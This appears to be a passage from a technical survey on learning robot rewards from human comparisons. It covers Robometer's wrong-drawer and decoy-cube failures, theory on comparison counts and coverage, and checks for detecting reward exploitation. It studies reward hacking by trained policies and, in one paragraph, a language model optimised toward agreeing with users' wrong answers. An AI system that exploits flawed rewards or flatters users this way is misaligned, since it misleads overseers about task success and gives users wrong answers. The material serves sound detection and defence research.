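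The answers still leave open how to change the reward. Suppose the hand-written reward gives a blocked ramp 10 and ordinary driving 6, and the person prefers ordinary driving. Adding 5 to ordinary driving or subtracting 5 from the blocked ramp would fit that answer equally well, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose also that a better way of merging, which neither policy has tried, has a hand-written reward of 8. The next policy will copy ordinary driving if the correction raises ordinary driving to 11, but it will try the new way of merging if the correction instead lowers the blocked ramp to 5.

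Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build a preference for lowering rewards into the loss. To the usual cross-entropy they add two penalties on the size of the correction:

- If the hand-written reward already orders a pair correctly, the loss penalises g² for both episodes.
- If it orders the pair wrongly, the loss penalises g² only for the episode that the person preferred.

Lowering the reward of the rejected episode adds no penalty. The penalties weaken as more pairs are ordered correctly, so later corrections can also raise rewards that were too low.

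Averaged over three runs, the method matched or beat every alternative in four simulations (traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and a small grid world). After two rounds, it did better than learning a reward from scratch in all of them except traffic, where the two tied. Two rounds took 722 comparisons in traffic and in the grid world, but 3,042 for glucose and 12,482 for the pandemic. A program made all the comparisons using the true reward, mostly between whole episodes. None of the simulations contains a robot arm or a walking body.

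The alternatives fail in the grid world, where an agent has to water tomatoes and a sprinkler makes them look watered when they aren't. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward learned from scratch credited every visit to a tomato, while the true reward credits only the first, so the agent kept returning to the same plant.

The residual reward models of Cao and colleagues also learn a correction, but from comparisons among the current policy's own episodes. In the grid world, that policy passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. It learned from the comparisons to value those three and never explored the rest of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the approach worked on robot arms because the hand-written rewards there already led the arm towards its task.

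A reference policy with random weights worked about as well as one that imitated people. The reference doesn't have to behave well, as long as it reaches states that the exploiting policy avoids. The range of states in the clips again seems to matter more than the quality of the behaviour.

### Reward models trained on a million recordings

Reward models get the largest head start from vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one with four billion parameters on over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. The model takes a video and an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and estimates the task's progress at each frame and whether the robot has succeeded.

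Progress is easy to label in a recording of an expert, where frame t out of T gets the value t/T. A failed attempt can't be labeled this way, because the robot may come close and then drop the object. Robometer therefore also learns from comparisons, which a program generates without human labeling. The program ranks a success above a failure at the same task, a recording of the instructed task above a recording of a different one, and a normal clip above one that plays partly backwards.

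Adding comparisons made the model much better at ranking attempts in scenes it had never seen. Liang and colleagues had it rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts, and scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages about 0 for a random one. The model scored 0.31 when trained on progress alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when those comparisons also included failed recordings.

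On a real arm, at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards also raised a general-purpose robot policy's success rate on a task from 20% to 85%. With rewards from an earlier model, RoboReward, the policy reached 55%. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake.

*RoboReward* (2026) reported that more accurate reward models trained better policies, and concluded that progress on its benchmark was a meaningful sign of real-world usefulness. Like *RoboReward*, *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses vision-language models to generate rewards during training.

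### Opening the wrong drawer

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues showed that a policy trained on these rewards can succeed at its task more often while also making a particular mistake more often. Their simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer was slightly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer open more than 20 mm further and did not complete the task.

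The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. Another 14.1% were wrong-drawer failures. The researchers then trained it for 5,040 episodes on Robometer's estimate of success. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy on how far the middle drawer had actually opened. Success rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-drawer failures changed by 1.6 points, which was within the noise.

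The table gives the percentage of attempts with each outcome, in simulation and on a real Franka arm that ran the policies without further training.

| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
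| True completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled after training on Robometer, from 8.3% to 24.2%. Each real-arm figure comes from 120 attempts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the gap between Robometer and true completion is about 4 to 25 points.

The scoring method that Liang and colleagues used on their real arm had the same problem. It adds up predicted progress and ends an episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In recorded drawer attempts, that threshold would have counted 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successes, but only 73% of real successes. Training on this score raised the success rate by 5.7 points and the wrong-drawer failure rate by 11.1 points.

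### Why the usual checks passed

An engineer would probably have trusted Robometer here, because it separated successes from failures and the success rate rose during training. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed attempt by the starting policy, Robometer gives the success the higher score with probability 0.850. If the failed attempt opened the wrong drawer, however, the probability is only 0.539, barely better than chance.

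The overall figure hides this because wrong-drawer failures were only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%. The other 352 mostly made little progress, and Robometer ranked successes above them with probability 0.914. The weighted average is

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85.

Robometer had learned what kind of action the instruction called for, but not which object. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", the scores dropped almost to zero. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one.

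Some of Robometer's training comparisons paired an instruction with a recording of a different task. Two tasks drawn from a million recordings will usually differ in much more than which of two similar drawers the robot moves, so the model could probably get most of these comparisons right without learning to tell the drawers apart. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene.

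### When a mistake becomes more common

To become more common, a mistake only has to score higher than the behaviour it replaces, not higher than success. Luo and colleagues derive this from a standard result about training that rewards high scores but penalises moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under that objective multiplies the starting probability of each possible attempt by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The drawer planner weighted its candidate plans the same way.

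If optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of attempts with a given outcome is then multiplied by about

(1 + average score for that outcome / β) / (1 + average score for all attempts / β).

This is greater than 1 exactly when the outcome scores above average. In the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. The overall average was lower because the remaining failures averaged about 0.18.

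If every attempt had exactly the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5, successes would grow from 17% to 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures, which also score high, would grow from 14% to 23%. Other failures, which achieved little, would shrink from 69% to 47%.

Something similar happened when Luo and colleagues trained another policy on Robometer. They compared attempts from the same random seeds before and after training. Of the attempts that had originally failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. The rule is only approximate for such training, because a policy can also learn movements it never made before.

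Stronger optimisation can also lower the success rate. In a more restricted experiment, training could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that the policy turns into movements. Robometer tended to score this policy's wrong-drawer failures above its successes. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer would notice this drop, which is the familiar sign of exploitation, but could more easily miss the milder case because the success rate improves.

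### Predicting which cube the robot would stack

Luo and colleagues tested the rule in advance on a second task, in which the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a similar decoy cube. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the cubes, it usually reached for the same place and stacked the other one. Because the policy's main alternative to stacking the target was stacking the decoy, the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes.

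Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. With a nearly red decoy in that position, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average, while stacking the target scored 0.55. The researchers predicted that training on Robometer's scores would make the policy stack the decoy more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. After training on true success instead, the policy never stacked the decoy.

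They predicted no increase in decoy stacks for two other set-ups. The first swapped the positions of the target and the nearly red decoy. The second kept the target in the position that Robometer scored lower, but alternated between nearly red and blue decoys during training, and Robometer's low scores for stacking the blue cube outweighed its higher scores for the decoy's position. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero in both set-ups, and success rose to 88% in the first and 84% in the second.

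The rule requires someone to work out which outcomes compete. After the cubes traded places, decoy stacks still averaged 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts, so using the average of all attempts as the baseline, as in the drawer task, would have given a false alarm. Across nine studies on the two tasks, the rule was right about whether the mistake would grow. In seven of them, the prediction was made before training. All nine used large visual reward models, on tasks the same researchers had designed.

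### Putting the other objects back

Wrong-drawer failures score well because an object the instruction doesn't name has moved. Luo and colleagues removed that part of the score without retraining Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they restored the scene at each of the eight moments shown to Robometer, put every unnamed object back where it had started, and rendered new images. If the arm had opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new images showed the arm in front of a cabinet whose upper drawer hadn't moved.

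The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion did. In the stacking set-up where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the retrained drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts.

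Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from resetting them. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, made the drawer policy much worse. The starting policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair needs a simulator that can put objects back, so it doesn't apply to training on a physical robot. It also assumes that the robot should get no credit for moving unnamed objects, which would be wrong if the robot had to move a cup out of the way first. Wrong-drawer failures grew throughout training, so stopping earlier would have reduced them but also reduced the gain in success. Gentler optimisation, which helped some of the planners, is therefore no substitute for the repair here.

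### What carries over to a few hundred comparisons

A shortage of data doesn't explain Robometer's error, and the error doesn't show that a small reward model would make the same one. A reward model trained on comparisons for a single drawer takes no instruction, so it can't misinterpret one. Its labellers know which drawer they want and can reject clips of the wrong one if they see any. Among 500 random pairs of the starting policy's attempts, about 24 would compare a success with a wrong-drawer failure. Nobody has tested whether 24 would be enough.

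The rule about competing outcomes still applies, because its derivation uses only the scores, whatever their source. This makes the labelling of failures more important than it looks. About 97 of those 500 pairs would show a wrong-drawer failure next to a different kind of failure, and many people might prefer the arm that at least opened something. A reward model that learned this preference could rank every success first and still score wrong-drawer failures above the average attempt, so mild optimisation would make them more common. Telling labellers to treat both kinds of failure as equally bad would reduce this risk.

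A control experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that a few hundred labels can be enough if they cover the relevant mistakes. They trained a simple classifier to predict success from the policy's camera features, using 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Three quarters of the attempts came from policies already trained on various rewards, including learned ones. Training a policy on the classifier's output raised its success rate by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures, compared with gains of 8.4 and 3.8 points for Robometer from the same starting policy. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score did not measurably improve the result. However, the labels were error-free, covered only one task, and rated single attempts instead of comparing them.

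## What theory says about test error and the number of comparisons

The classifier in the drawer experiments needed only 384 labels, probably because they covered the relevant mistakes. Coverage also matters in theory. More comparisons reduce a reward model's average error on clips like the labelled ones, but a policy can still do badly if it moves to behaviour those clips rarely show.

### Learning a weighted sum of features

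The best-understood case is a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, such as forward speed and height. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that if people answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted weights satisfy

error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant whose value the proof leaves open, and γ depends on how large the rewards can be. The error is the root-mean-square difference, over the labelled pairs, between the learned and true gaps in reward. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and twice as many features require roughly twice as many comparisons.

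This error depends only on how the labelled clips differ. If both clips in every pair show the robot at the same height, height cancels out of every comparison, and its weight in the fitted reward could take any value without raising the error. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can identify only the combinations of weights that change differences in reward.

### Why large rewards need more comparisons

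The factor γ is

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)),

where L limits the size of a segment's feature totals and B limits the size of the weights, so LB limits the size of a segment's total reward. Raising LB from 1 to 5 lowers γ from 0.197 to 0.0066. Because the bound contains γ², it then requires about 875 times as many comparisons for the same error.

The reason is that a comparison carries little information when one segment is much better than the other. If two segments differ by 1, people pick the better one 73% of the time, and how often they make mistakes shows how large the gap is. People pick the better segment 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, so it takes a great many answers to tell those two gaps apart.

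The figure of 875 is uncertain. Two totals between −LB and LB can differ by up to 2LB, and the proof by Zhu and colleagues uses 2LB in the formula for γ, although their stated result uses LB. With 2LB, the factor is about 5 million. But under the usual large-sample formula for the same fit, which depends on γ instead of γ², raising the gap in every labelled pair from 1 to 5 would require only about 30 times as many comparisons.

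Bounds like this help show what the error depends on, but they don't predict how many labels a real project needs. With ten features, a 5% chance of failure and LB = 5, even the smaller version of the bound is about 12C after 2,000 comparisons. No two segments can differ by more than 10, so unless C is small, the bound rules out almost nothing.

### Small error, wrong action

Zhu and colleagues also show that a policy can choose badly no matter how many comparisons there are. Their example has four actions and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

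| Action | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose a person compares A with B 999 times and B with C once. With probability 0.27, they pick B over C, although B is worse. If they do, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight, so the policy chooses A or B instead of D and loses at least 1. More comparisons of A with B can't correct this, because A and B have the same first feature. The error measure would still be low, because even if the learned gap between B and C were wrong by 3, one such pair in 1,000 would produce a root-mean-square error of only 0.095.

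The remedy is to score each policy pessimistically, by the lowest value that any plausible set of weights would give it. In the example, with action C as the reference point, A and B get poor scores because they differ from C in the first feature, whose weight is estimated from one comparison. D differs from C only in the second feature, whose weight is estimated from 999 comparisons, so pessimism lowers its score only a little.

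The guarantee for the pessimistic policy requires the data to cover the best policy, but not every bad alternative. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy improved as comparisons accumulated, while the ordinary policy, which used the same fitted weights, did not.

### How many comparisons a planner needs

Bakshi and Bose combine this result with their own bound on what errors can cost a planner. A planner can be certain of some gain from searching once the error spread is smaller than the standard deviation of the predicted returns, S. For a reward linear in known features, and leaving out a small correction, this holds when

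n > C² × C_q × (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² × S²).

The coverage term C_q measures how much more the planner's candidate plans vary than the labelled pairs did. It is the largest ratio, over all combinations of features, of a combination's variance across the candidate plans to its mean squared difference within the labelled pairs. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to C_q. If the largest ratio comes from the hand's sideways position, which typically differs by 2 cm within the labelled pairs but varies by 6 cm across the plans, then C_q is (6/2)² = 9. The planner therefore needs nine times as many comparisons as it would if the plans also varied by 2 cm, provided S stays the same.

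If every feature varied twice as much across the plans, C_q and S² would both quadruple and the required number of comparisons would not change. The number would rise if the extra variation were in features that the labelled pairs hardly tested and that contribute little to predicted return.

This helps explain why comparisons of the planner's own episodes were so effective on the drawer task. Those episodes probably differed from one another in more of the ways that the candidate plans did, which would lower C_q. But the reward models for that task were neural networks, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them. The threshold of about 1,200 comparisons came from the experiment, not from this calculation.

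### A yank that is rare in the data

Outside the linear case, a low average error is even less informative about what the policy will do. Suppose an arm can open a drawer with a smooth pull, which has a true reward of 1, or with a yank that breaks the handle, which has a true reward of 0. Yanks make up 0.1% of the recorded attempts. The reward model correctly scores a pull at 1 but scores a yank at 3.

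The average error on the recordings is 0.003. About 0.2% of random pairs contain one pull and one yank, so a learned reward that ranks all of these wrongly loses only 0.2 percentage points of held-out accuracy. Yet a policy that maximises the learned reward yanks every time and gets no true reward. A set of 500 random comparisons would include one such pair on average, and 37% of sets that size would include none.

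Suppose an action makes up a share ε of the data and its true reward is Δ below the best. If the reward model overrates only that action, by slightly more than Δ, the action will look best, but the average error will rise by only about εΔ. If Δ is 1 and the accepted average error is 0.01, the policy could end up choosing any action that makes up less than 1% of the data.

If every action makes up at least a share m of the data, an average error of τ limits the loss to τ/m, because neither the best action nor the chosen one can be badly misjudged. This bound is little help in continuous control, where there are infinitely many movements and most never appear in the data. A guarantee then has to assume something about how the rewards of different movements are related.

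### What a penalty for straying can do

A penalty for moving away from a reference policy can keep the yank rare. Under the exp(score/β) rule from the wrong-drawer analysis, how rare it stays depends on β, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The table shows the results if yanks are as common under the reference policy as in the recordings.

| β | Attempts that are yanks | True return | Coverage factor | Upper bound on loss |
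|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 0.95 | 52 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 74.9% | 0.25 | 749 | 13.5 |

The reward model and its error on the recordings are the same in every row. The policy changes abruptly from mostly good to mostly bad, so an engineer could not have inferred from a safe result at β = 0.5 that β = 0.25 was safe.

The last two columns apply a theorem from Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, which concerns language models but uses the same kind of penalty. It states that

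loss ≤ (1 / 2β) × coverage factor × variance of the error on the labelled data.

The loss is measured on the true reward minus the penalty. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between how often a trained policy produces some behaviour and how often the labelled data contain it. The maximum is taken over policies trained on the learned reward, the true reward or any blend of the two. In the example, the variance of the error is 0.009, and at β = 0.25 the theorem multiplies it by 749 and then by 2. The resulting bound of about 13.5 guarantees nothing, because rewards here lie between 0 and 1.

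The penalty also doesn't correct the reward model. It depends only on the score and the reference policy, so it discourages a rare movement that deserves its score of 3 as much as an equally rare yank that was wrongly given a 3. A strong penalty therefore makes the policy safer partly by preventing improvements.

New labels can correct the score, but they need to cover behaviour the optimiser might favour. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a case where many different bad outputs together make up a small share ε of what the reference model produces. Finding them all by labelling the reference model's own outputs takes roughly 1/ε times as many labels as drawing outputs from a distribution designed to cover whatever the optimiser might favour.

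They tested this with a language model that answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising it for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% when the 256 labels came from the designed distribution. Each label gave the exact true reward, which is more information than a comparison gives, but the result agrees with the planner experiments on where to collect labels.

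### Covering every step is not enough

Coverage is harder to achieve for robots because they act in sequences. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, the target policy takes an action that the recorded policy took half the time. Each step is well covered, but only about one recording in a million contains the whole sequence. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that covering single steps can leave a loss in performance that no number of comparisons removes, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

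For example, in a two-step task, every recording might show the arm either approaching slowly and gripping firmly or approaching fast and gripping loosely. If people prefer the first combination, we can't tell from their answers whether they care about the approach or the grip. The best behaviour may be a fast approach with a firm grip, which no recording contains.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also concludes that learning offline from comparisons is strictly harder than learning from rewards at each step. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a more hopeful result from 2025 for a related problem, where each trajectory has its own outcome signal instead of being compared with another. That work recovers rewards for single steps from the outcomes of whole trajectories,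 and the amount of data it needs depends only on coverage of individual steps.

### Neural networks and simple rewards

The linear guarantee doesn't cover neural reward models, because their features change during training. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward curves as the weights change. This term is zero for a linear reward, but for a nonlinear one it doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate. The paper doesn't settle whether a better proof could remove it.

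Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee that can apply to rewards modelled by neural networks. It requires that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true reward and that the data cover the target policy. The learned policy must also be pessimistic, meaning it is chosen to do well under the least favourable reward that still fits the human comparisons. Finding such a policy is computationally hard in general, and most of the robot experiments instead maximised one fitted reward or an average of several.

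The bound also grows with the complexity of the rewards the model can represent. For a linear reward, this complexity is roughly the number of features. If each of the 4,096 weights in the middle of the 2017 network counted as a feature, the linear formula would require around a thousand times as many comparisons as it would for a reward with four features. Yet 700 comparisons were enough to train good policies.

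One likely reason is that the true rewards were simple. When few rewards are plausible, a small number of comparisons can be enough to distinguish them. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for learning from differences between numerical rewards. The part of their squared-error bound that depends on the number of candidate rewards grows only with the logarithm of that number, so going from a thousand candidates to a million roughly doubles it.

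A simple reward also makes coverage easier, because a rule learned from slow clips can still hold at speeds no clip contains. In the drawer example, if damage were proportional to a known force feature, a learner could infer that a yank is bad from comparisons of gentle pulls with slightly rougher ones. It couldn't locate the feeding reward's peak in this way if all the clips came from only one side of the mouth.

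A neural network has no built-in information that the reward is simple, so training has to find the simple solution among the many that fit the comparisons. Penalties on large weights probably help, as does collecting comparisons while the policy learns. On HalfCheetah, 700 comparisons collected this way were enough in 2017, but the 780 offline comparisons that Tien and colleagues used were not.

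## Checks that show whether a learned reward is being exploited

Nobody can tell from theory whether 700 comparisons will be enough for a new task, so a laboratory has to test the learned reward. Nobody has the true reward for a real task, so the most useful checks use a person's judgment or a direct measurement in its place.

| Check | Main cost | Needs the true reward? | Possible on a physical robot? |
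|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, split by failure type | Sorting recordings by outcome | No | Yes |
| Blind comparisons of the trained policy | 50 to 200 comparisons | No | Yes |
| Ranking the optimiser's candidates | 100 to 400 comparisons | No | Yes, most easily with a simulator |
| Sweep of optimisation strength | Several sets of trials | No, if a person can count successes | Yes, with care |
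| Retraining test | Many training runs | No, if a person judges the new policies | Usually only in simulation |
| Constant or random reward | One or more training runs each | No, if a person can count successes | Yes, with offline training |
| Changed conditions | Trials, then retraining | No | Yes for the trials |
| Reward distance | Seconds to hours of computing | Yes, or a trusted substitute | Only with a substitute |
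| Gradient inspection | Minutes | No | Yes |
| Search for high-scoring bad behaviour | Computing and a person's time | No | Safer in simulation |

### Held-out accuracy, split by type of failure

The first check is accuracy on held-out comparisons, because it needs no new labels. If accuracy is low, the reward model lacks an important input or has learned little from the comparisons. Even high accuracy is evidence only about behaviour like that in the labelled clips, and the estimate is imprecise. If 50 of 500 comparisons are held out, an accuracy of 0.88 has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

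Accuracy usually ignores ties. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced, includes them:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward orders as the person did, and Q is the number it orders the other way. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only by the person. Suppose a person ties 30 of 100 pairs, and the reward orders 50 of the other 70 as the person did and 20 the other way. Accuracy on those 70 pairs is 71%, but the coefficient is 30/√(70 × 100), or 0.36, on a scale from −1 to 1.

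Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune a hand-written reward for landing a simulated spacecraft until it matched an expert's comparisons. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the trajectory alignment coefficient while tuning, and in 20% otherwise. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only five or six people. Like accuracy, the coefficient can miss exploitation if all the pairs come from the original recordings.

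Accuracy should then be measured separately for each type of failure, because high accuracy on easy failures can hide errors on a serious one, as happened when Robometer rewarded opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues turn this into a check to run before training. Someone records the starting policy's attempts, sorts them into successes and types of failure, and compares each failure type's average score with that of the attempts it could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person can sort the attempts from video.

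In a set of restricted drawer experiments, average scores were a better guide than ranking accuracy to how much more common wrong-drawer failures became. That increase had a correlation of 0.80 with how far the failures scored above the average attempt, but only 0.10 with how accurately the learned reward ranked successes above them.

The check can't detect a kind of failure that the starting policy never produces. It can also miss harm done in an attempt that completes the task. Luo and colleagues found that the rate of pulling the wrong drawer open rose by 10.9 percentage points after training on Robometer when they counted only failed attempts, and by 15.7 points when they also counted attempts that completed the task.

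### Blind comparisons of the trained policy

Once a policy has trained on the reward, people should compare its behaviour with that of earlier versions. The laboratory saves the policy at several points in training, records each version from the same starting states, and shows the recordings in random order without version numbers or predicted returns. If predicted return keeps rising but people increasingly prefer earlier versions, the policy is probably exploiting the reward.

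The recordings should include whole episodes. Any two seconds of the endless Pong volleys from 2017 would have looked like competent play.

Fifty comparisons are enough to detect a large decline. If the two versions are equally good, the newer one will win about 36% to 64% of comparisons in 95% of such tests. With 200 comparisons, the range is about 43% to 57%. A fall in predicted return doesn't rule out exploitation, because on the plate-sliding task predicted and true return fell together once the planner searched hard.

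### Ranking what the optimiser has to choose between

A planner chooses among variations on one plan, and these may be much harder to rank than the labelled clips. To test this, someone can sample pairs of plans that start from the same state, render both in a simulator and ask a person which is better. Without a simulator, the robot can carry out both plans from the same starting position.

The pairs should come from both the states that the original policy reaches and those that hard search reaches. In nearly every setting where search backfired, Bakshi and Bose found that the reward model ranked plans less accurately in the hard-search states than in the original policy's states.

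One hundred pairs give only a rough answer. Suppose the reward model orders 60 of them correctly. The standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The formula used to calibrate the planner converts the share into a correlation with true return of

sin(π × (0.60 − 0.50)) = 0.31.

The share could be between 50% and 70% (two standard errors either way), which puts the correlation between about 0 and 0.59. The planner shouldn't search at all if the correlation is near 0, but a moderate search would probably help if it is near 0.59. Four hundred pairs with the same share would narrow the range to between 0.16 and 0.45.

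Ties widen the range. If a person calls 70 of the 100 pairs ties and the reward model gets 60% of the rest right, the range is roughly −0.25 to 0.77. The drawer rankings had about that share of ties. A cautious laboratory can use the lower end of the range to set the search. When Bakshi and Bose did this, the planner lost less in its worst states but also gained less elsewhere.

### A sweep of optimisation strength

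Varying the strength of optimisation shows how far the reward can be optimised before it is exploited. For a planner, the engineer changes only the temperature or the number of candidate plans. For a trained policy, the engineer compares versions saved during training. For each setting or saved version, the engineer records the predicted return and a measure that doesn't depend on the reward model, such as the number of times the drawer opened.

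In simulation, repeating the sweep with the true reward shows whether the planner is at fault, as it partly was on Hopper. On a physical robot, the main difficulty is running enough trials. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and twenty in twenty with up to 14%.

A sweep has to include stronger optimisation than the robot will use, because behaviour can change abruptly, as it did in the drawer example.

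### Retraining and uninformative rewards

The retraining test is the most direct check on whether someone can reuse a reward. It is also one of the checks that require the most training, because it needs several independently learned rewards and several new policies for each. A small laboratory might manage three rewards and three policies for each, which would still catch a reward that fails most of the time.

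If a new policy fails, the laboratory can compare its predicted return with that of a policy known to be good. As with the Reacher and HalfCheetah rewards, this comparison shows whether the problem is in the reward or the training.

Comparing the policy with one trained on a constant or random reward matters most when training uses fixed recordings or when episodes end at a fall. This comparison can't detect exploitation of a learned reward that helps at first but misleads later.

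### A fragile policy or a fragile reward

A policy can fail in changed conditions even though its reward is sound. If the robot falls when someone pushes it, adds weight to a leg, changes the floor or starts it in an unusual posture, it may be because the policy never practised recovering. The reward is at fault only if it also leads a policy trained under the new conditions to behave badly.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the opposite case. A person prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The robot goes to A, as it should. If something later blocks A, the robot goes to C, which the person likes least.

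They also ran an experiment that separates the two cases. A simulated point had to steer around a wall to reach a goal, and they then moved the wall. The table shows average true returns, where values closer to zero are better. Two of the rewards were learned from demonstrations, using a method that trains a policy and a reward together.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, original wall | New policy, moved wall |
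|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from synthetic comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Policies that had learned the original maze ran straight into the moved wall. The reward learned from comparisons could still train a good policy for the new maze, so the fault was in the policies, not the reward. The rewards learned from demonstrations failed to train new policies even with the wall in its original place, although the policies trained alongside those rewards worked.

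To tell the cases apart, a laboratory needs to test the old policy in the new conditions and train a new policy there on the frozen reward. If retraining is too expensive, a person can steer the robot through a recovery by remote control and check whether the reward model scores the recording higher than one of a fall. This tests only the recoveries the person thought of.

### A judge who did not label the training data

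Most of these checks use a person's judgement, and that person shouldn't be the one who labelled the training data. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the reward model's, the two will agree less often, so the reward model will look worse than it is and the laboratory will be too cautious. But the reward model can look better than it is when the judge shares its errors. Bakshi and Bose prove this for their calibration method.

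Agreement between two labellers doesn't show that either judges close cases well. The two authors labelled the same 100 pairs of drawer clips and agreed on all 73 pairs where both gave a definite answer. Yet when they ranked the planner's candidates, one author's rankings led to a planner that relied too heavily on the reward model, and the other's led to a planner that barely searched.

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object would look the same to a second person watching from the same camera, so that person could make the same mistake. A different view or a physical measurement is a more independent check. For a drawer, measuring how far it opened with a ruler is enough.

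### How EPIC compares two rewards

When the true reward is available, a laboratory can compare it directly with the learned one. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. A programmer might, for example, choose any function Φ of the robot's state and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This is called potential shaping. If Φ is higher near a target, the robot gets a bonus for approaching and a matching penalty for retreating. Over a long episode, the discounted sum of these additions shrinks to −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can change, so the best policy stays the same.

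EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, removes shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. Shaping adds −Φ(s) to both the first term and the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts that average, so the two cancel. The shaping at s′ cancels against the average reward for leaving s′, and the last term removes the remaining constants.

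EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of moves, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. Because the distance is based on correlation, it doesn't change when a reward is doubled or a constant is added to it. Ignoring an added constant is harmless only if episodes can't end early.

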